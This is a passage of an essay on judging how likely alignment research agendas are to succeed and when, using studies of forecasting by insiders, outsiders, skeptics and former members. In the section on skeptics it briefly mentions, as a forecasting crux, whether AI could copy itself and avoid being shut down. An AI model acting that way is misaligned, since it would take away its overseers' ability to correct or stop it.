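The closest test on research projects comes from cancer medicine. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 oncologists to each forecast whether five ongoing trials in their own specialty (genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer) would achieve their primary outcome. The average forecast was a 34% chance of success, and 40% of the trials succeeded.

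The oncologists were too pessimistic by 6 percentage points, whereas the principal investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed were too optimistic about their own trials by 16. Chance could easily account for the 6-point error, because it amounts to less than one trial out of fifteen (five in each of three specialties).

The oncologists' forecasts were nearly unbiased but not very useful. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Their AUC was 0.52, so they could hardly tell a trial that would succeed from one that would fail. Pooling their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but not the AUC, which was 0.43. The investigators had an AUC of 0.76 when forecasting their own results. If these numbers are typical, a funder should use insiders' forecasts to rank projects and outsiders' forecasts to set the average probability of success, for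 example by lowering all the insiders' forecasts until their average matches the outsiders'.

McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), sometimes taken as evidence that outsiders are unduly pessimistic, may be an early account of the data in the university's later oncologist study. It describes unpublished work by Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues, in which cancer experts forecast more than a dozen trials. The predictions were not very accurate and "if anything were too pessimistic", but the notice gives no figures. Kimmelman is also an author of the oncologist study, and the number of trials and the direction of the error both fit, so a funder shouldn't count the two as separate findings.

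Outsiders did better in Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, in which 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma made 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials. Half of them first practised on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The practice made no clear difference. Both groups could tell likely successes from likely failures (AUCs of 0.70 and 0.73) almost as well as the investigators could for their own trials.

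The specialists' calibration index was 0.01. If this is the usual measure, the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, their overall bias was at most about 12 percentage points in either direction. The average error was therefore small in two studies of outsiders, but the studies differed on whether outsiders could predict which trials would succeed. With 15 and 25 trials, this difference could be due to chance.

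Outsiders can also be far too optimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether other teams would repeat five published laboratory findings. None of the attempts succeeded. The forecasts of whether the new result would be statistically significant had a Brier score of 0.55. Because every outcome was a failure, this score is the average squared forecast, and it corresponds to forecasts of about 74%. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, only a fifth of those forecasts leaned the right way. Forecasts about the size of the effect were more accurate, with a score of 0.26. Closer expertise didn't help, as respondents with identified expertise scored worse on significance (0.61) than those with general expertise (0.52).

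The direction of the error may depend on what outsiders compare the project with. Oncologists have watched many promising treatments fail, whereas the researchers in the replication survey were judging published findings that had each reported a positive result. An outsider who knows an alignment agenda only from its papers and talks is much like those researchers, and she may be nearly as hopeful as the insiders even without a stake in it.

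### Outsiders who were too slow

In June 2020, Kane and colleagues questioned 28 COVID-19 vaccine experts, who gave dates that proved too late. The experts had a median of 25 years' experience. Most worked in universities and most were based in Canada, so few are likely to have belonged to the companies running the largest trials. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) gives their average answers for three milestones.

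| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | Spring 2021 in the US |

All three milestones arrived before the experts' average "soonest" date. Pfizer announced 90% efficacy on 9 November, according to *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. The time from the survey to that announcement was about half what the experts' best guess had implied. The experts had also given the first large trial a 40% chance of failing to show a benefit.

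Forecasters with no connection to vaccines expected an even longer wait. On 18 May 2020, Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by people with strong forecasting records, published a median forecast that gave a 51% chance that no vaccine would be widely available until April 2022 or later, according to BloombergQuint's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. A week later the company's forecast was much more optimistic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these forecasters had a month's less information than the experts, but a funder who relied on the 18 May forecast would have expected a vaccine about a year too late.

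### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts' forecasts about AI with those of outsiders. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

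| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who were further from the field, made larger errors. All four outcomes reflect the same surge in language models, and if they count as a single event, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1.

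In climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, and experts were further off than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

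The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Someone who knew only that experts tend to be more hopeful couldn't have known which group to believe. Alignment agendas probably have more in common with carbon removal than with AI benchmarks. Benchmark scores improve with money and computing power that companies are already spending, while carbon removal in 2022 worked only on a tiny scale and had no long trend to extrapolate.

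Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Being an outsider therefore does not by itself make someone a good forecaster, and the superforecasters' advantage over the public must come from skill or effort. Individual experts and superforecasters were also no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or continue the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

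The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Accurate forecasters held views across the whole range, so a funder who used these scores to decide whom to trust would still have found the best forecasters disagreeing about the distant future.

#### The 2026 results

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

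The score came from just 15 problems, so the experts' forecast, which seems five years too slow, was off by only a few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment published with the results, the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a new measurement put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than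 seven months left in the year.

The order of the groups had also changed. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts, and gave 2047 for AGI, compared with the experts' 2050. (Both AGI dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.) Since mid-2025 the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 more than the experts had, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20. The public, furthest from the field, had barely moved and still expected eight-hour tasks only in 2037. A correction based on the first tournament, such as assuming that AI will progress somewhat faster than superforecasters predict, would now be out of date.

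These forecasts are about what AI can do, so they affect alignment estimates mostly by changing how much time an agenda seems to have before very capable AI arrives. The researcher in the first example gave her agenda a 10% chance if very capable AI was four years away and 20% if it was eight. Suppose an outsider agrees with both estimates but expects very capable AI in eight years when it is actually four years away. The outsider will answer 20% when the right answer is 10%, and will seem more optimistic than the researcher despite having no stake in the agenda.

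### Skeptics are selected too

People become known as skeptics of an agenda by having an unusually low opinion of it and saying so. In the worked example of a 20-year agenda, the vocal skeptics' estimates were about as far off as the insiders'. A skeptic who has published a critique also has something to lose if the agenda succeeds. A funder who looks for the best-known critic will therefore tend to find someone whose doubts are stronger, and harder to give up, than those of the typical person who considered the agenda and decided not to work on it.

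Discussion between skeptics and believers doesn't reliably narrow their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one attempt. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse of civilization) by 2100.

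The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views of the long-term risk.

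| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Measured in percentage points, nearly all the change came from the concerned group. Measured in odds, the two groups changed about equally, since the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. The groups remained far apart, with the concerned group's odds going from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

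Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the groups' disagreement, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed mostly on speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

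One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close the gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The concerned participants' top cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. So if an alignment agenda succeeded, the concerned group might become much more hopeful while the skeptics hardly changed their forecasts.

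A commenter on the results argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased than the skeptics, because people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair point about stakes, but a superforecaster's reputation depends on not being taken in by dramatic stories, and the skeptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption helps forecasters on most questions, but it had just led the skeptics to forecast AI benchmarks badly.

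Another commenter thought the concerned group favored long theoretical arguments because of the position it was defending. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while someone who expects a break with it needs a theory. Similarly, a skeptic of a research agenda can cite all the agendas that failed, while an insider has to explain why hers is different, so her case will sound more speculative even when she is right.

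For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Ten skeptics who read and trust each other therefore provide much less information than ten independent skeptics would. A funder will probably learn more by asking one of them which step of the agenda she expects to fail, and what result within two years would prove her wrong, than by asking all ten when the agenda will succeed.

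### The people who left

People who have left an agenda know it and have less reason to promote it. Including them also reduces the survivorship bias that comes from surveying only current staff.

Suppose 100 people joined the agenda in the same year. Five years later, the 40 who still work on it estimate on average that success is 8 years away, and the 60 who have left estimate 25 years (all averages here are geometric means). Weighting each group by its size gives 8^0.4 × 25^0.6, or about 16 years, twice what a survey of current staff would give.

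The funder has to reach the leavers for this to work. If 32 of the 40 stayers answer but only 12 of the 60 leavers do, the average of the answers is 11 years. It helps to weight the two groups by their true sizes again, but only if the 12 are typical of the 60, and they may not be, because people leave for different reasons. The 25-year average could be made up like this:

| Reason for leaving | Number | Estimate |
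|---|---|---|
| Better pay | 20 | 10 years |
| Burnout | 15 | 20 years |
| A better idea | 25 | 60 years |

Researchers who left for better pay view the agenda much as those who stayed do. Those who left for a better idea are the most likely to write about their decision, so a funder who relies on published farewells will get an estimate of 60 years. These researchers are also now insiders on another agenda, and insiders tend to underrate rival agendas. Some people leave because they are hopeful. One researcher quit AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, so a funder who assumes that every departure reflects doubt about the agenda would misread his.

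Even a survey of all 100 people who joined would miss those who never did. Averaging the whole cohort's estimates, which gives 16 years, corrects for departures but not for selection at entry. If 500 others considered the agenda, declined and would say 30 years, the average for everyone who considered it is about 28 years. But the people who declined know less about the work, so the funder can't assume that 28 years is the better estimate.

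#### Asking people why they left

Employers have the same problem with exit interviews. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons employees gave for leaving in their exit interviews with the reasons they gave 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%. The later answers are probably more candid, since people who are leaving still want a reference, but after 18 months they may also have forgotten their reasons or settled on a better story.

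An alignment researcher who leaves an agenda has reason to be polite about it, because the field is small and she may want to work with the same people again or get funding from them. Her farewell message may say that she wants to try something new when she thinks the agenda is hopeless. A funder could ask her when she expects the agenda to succeed, once as she leaves and again after a year or two. If the second estimate is much later and she has learned nothing new about the work, the difference probably comes from tact in the first answer or hindsight in the second.

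Sociologists who study religious movements have argued for decades about how far to trust former members. For *Post-Involvement Attitudes of Voluntary Defectors* (1984), Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left controversial religious groups. About two thirds felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten said the group had duped or brainwashed them. In Solomon's 1981 survey of former Unification Church members, those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement judged the church more harshly. The angriest accounts got most of the publicity but were evidently not typical, and the people former members spent time with after leaving seem to have influenced what they remembered.

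Leaving a research agenda is usually less of a break than leaving a religion, since most people who do it just change projects. Still, someone who joins a rival team will hear many arguments against the old agenda, while someone who moves to an AI company's product team may hear none. That difference alone could lead them to different estimates of when the agenda will succeed.

#### When a whole team changes direction

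Sometimes the leaders of an agenda abandon it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began new research directions in 2017 and kept most of the results private. In its update at the end of 2020, it reported limited progress on these directions and said its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to looking for more promising paths.

Outsiders could hardly have corrected MIRI's early hopes, because they couldn't see the work. Insiders corrected them after about three years. A funder who checked the staff list for departures would have missed this change of mind, since many of the same people still worked there. Giving up on one approach didn't make MIRI hopeful about the others. By early 2024 it had prioritized policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's verdict on its own agenda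 is strong evidence, because it was an admission against MIRI's interests. It should get more weight than MIRI's views on other people's agendas, since the group was pessimistic about alignment all along.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simpler method. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can understand each one. In March 2025 the team reported that it had used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and that a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the internal activity, did better.

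Anyone with a model and the tools can repeat that comparison, so it doesn't matter much whether the team was tired of the subject or had found something more exciting. The result covers a limited set of tasks, and sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. But a funder can check the result, unlike an estimate of 25 years from someone who has left. Neither MIRI nor DeepMind offered a new date for success.

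### Comparing practical designs

A funder can combine these groups in several ways, and every design leaves some bias in place.

| Design | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Survey everyone who joined in a given year | Survivorship | Selection at entry; leavers' grievances or tact |
| Ask people before they choose an agenda | Selection at entry; attachment to the agenda | Selection into the field; errors that everyone shares |
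| Collect answers anonymously | Motivated reporting; pessimism signaling | Selection; motivated belief; the planning fallacy |
| Score short-term milestones | Overconfidence about the next steps | Errors about the final goal; easy choice of milestones |
| Bracket with groups that have opposite biases | Reliance on one group's bias | Any error that both groups share |

Surveying an entry cohort requires a list of who joined. A funder can start one today at almost no cost, but a historian would struggle to reconstruct it later. The survey should also ask when each person last followed the work closely, because someone who left three years ago is judging the agenda as it was then.

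Asking people for estimates before they choose an agenda is the only one of these designs that directly measures selection at entry. A training programme could ask 200 newcomers how long each agenda on offer would take to succeed, then record which one each person joins. Suppose the average estimate for one agenda is 20 years across the whole group, but 7 years among the people who later join it. Selection explains the difference, because nobody had yet worked on the agenda or raised money for it. If the joiners' average later rises to 12 years, the extra five years come from what they have learned, new motives, or both.

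Newcomers know little, but averaging many of their estimates can make up for some of that. If individual estimates are as spread out as in the earlier examples (0.7 on the log scale), the average of 200 independent ones has a standard error of about 5%. If the newcomers have all read the same introductory course, though, they could share an error that averaging doesn't remove.

Anonymity seemed to help in Pezzo's experiment, but it works less well in a small team. If a survey of ten insiders asks for their seniority and the year they joined, they know their leader can probably identify most of them.

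Milestones give quick feedback, but a funder needs a fair number of them to learn much. If insiders give their milestones an average 70% chance of success and half succeed, the insiders look 20 points too optimistic. With 10 independent milestones, the standard error of the success rate is about 16 points, so bad luck could explain the gap. With 25, it falls to 10 points, and bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A team can also choose milestones it is sure to meet, so someone else should choose some of them. Even then, the funder will learn mostly about the next year's work, and a team that always delivers its software on time may still be working on an idea that can't succeed.

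Bracketing means asking one group expected to predict a date that is too early and another expected to predict one that is too late, and assuming that the truth lies between them. The planning fallacy experiments give it some support, because the students and observers erred in opposite directions. But the vaccine experts and the professional forecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and so did both groups in the AI tournament. Before relying on a bracket, a funder needs a reason beyond the groups' disagreement to think that they err in opposite directions.

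Even a bracket that contains the truth may be too wide to help. The skeptics and the concerned participants ended at 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the odds on a log scale gives 1.7%. The two groups' answers give the funder no basis for choosing between these methods, yet that choice would affect the estimate more than anything the participants learned in eight weeks. For the agenda with the eight-year median, a bracket of 8 to 25 years would be much more manageable. The funder could narrow it by finding out which step the two groups disagree about and paying someone to try it first.
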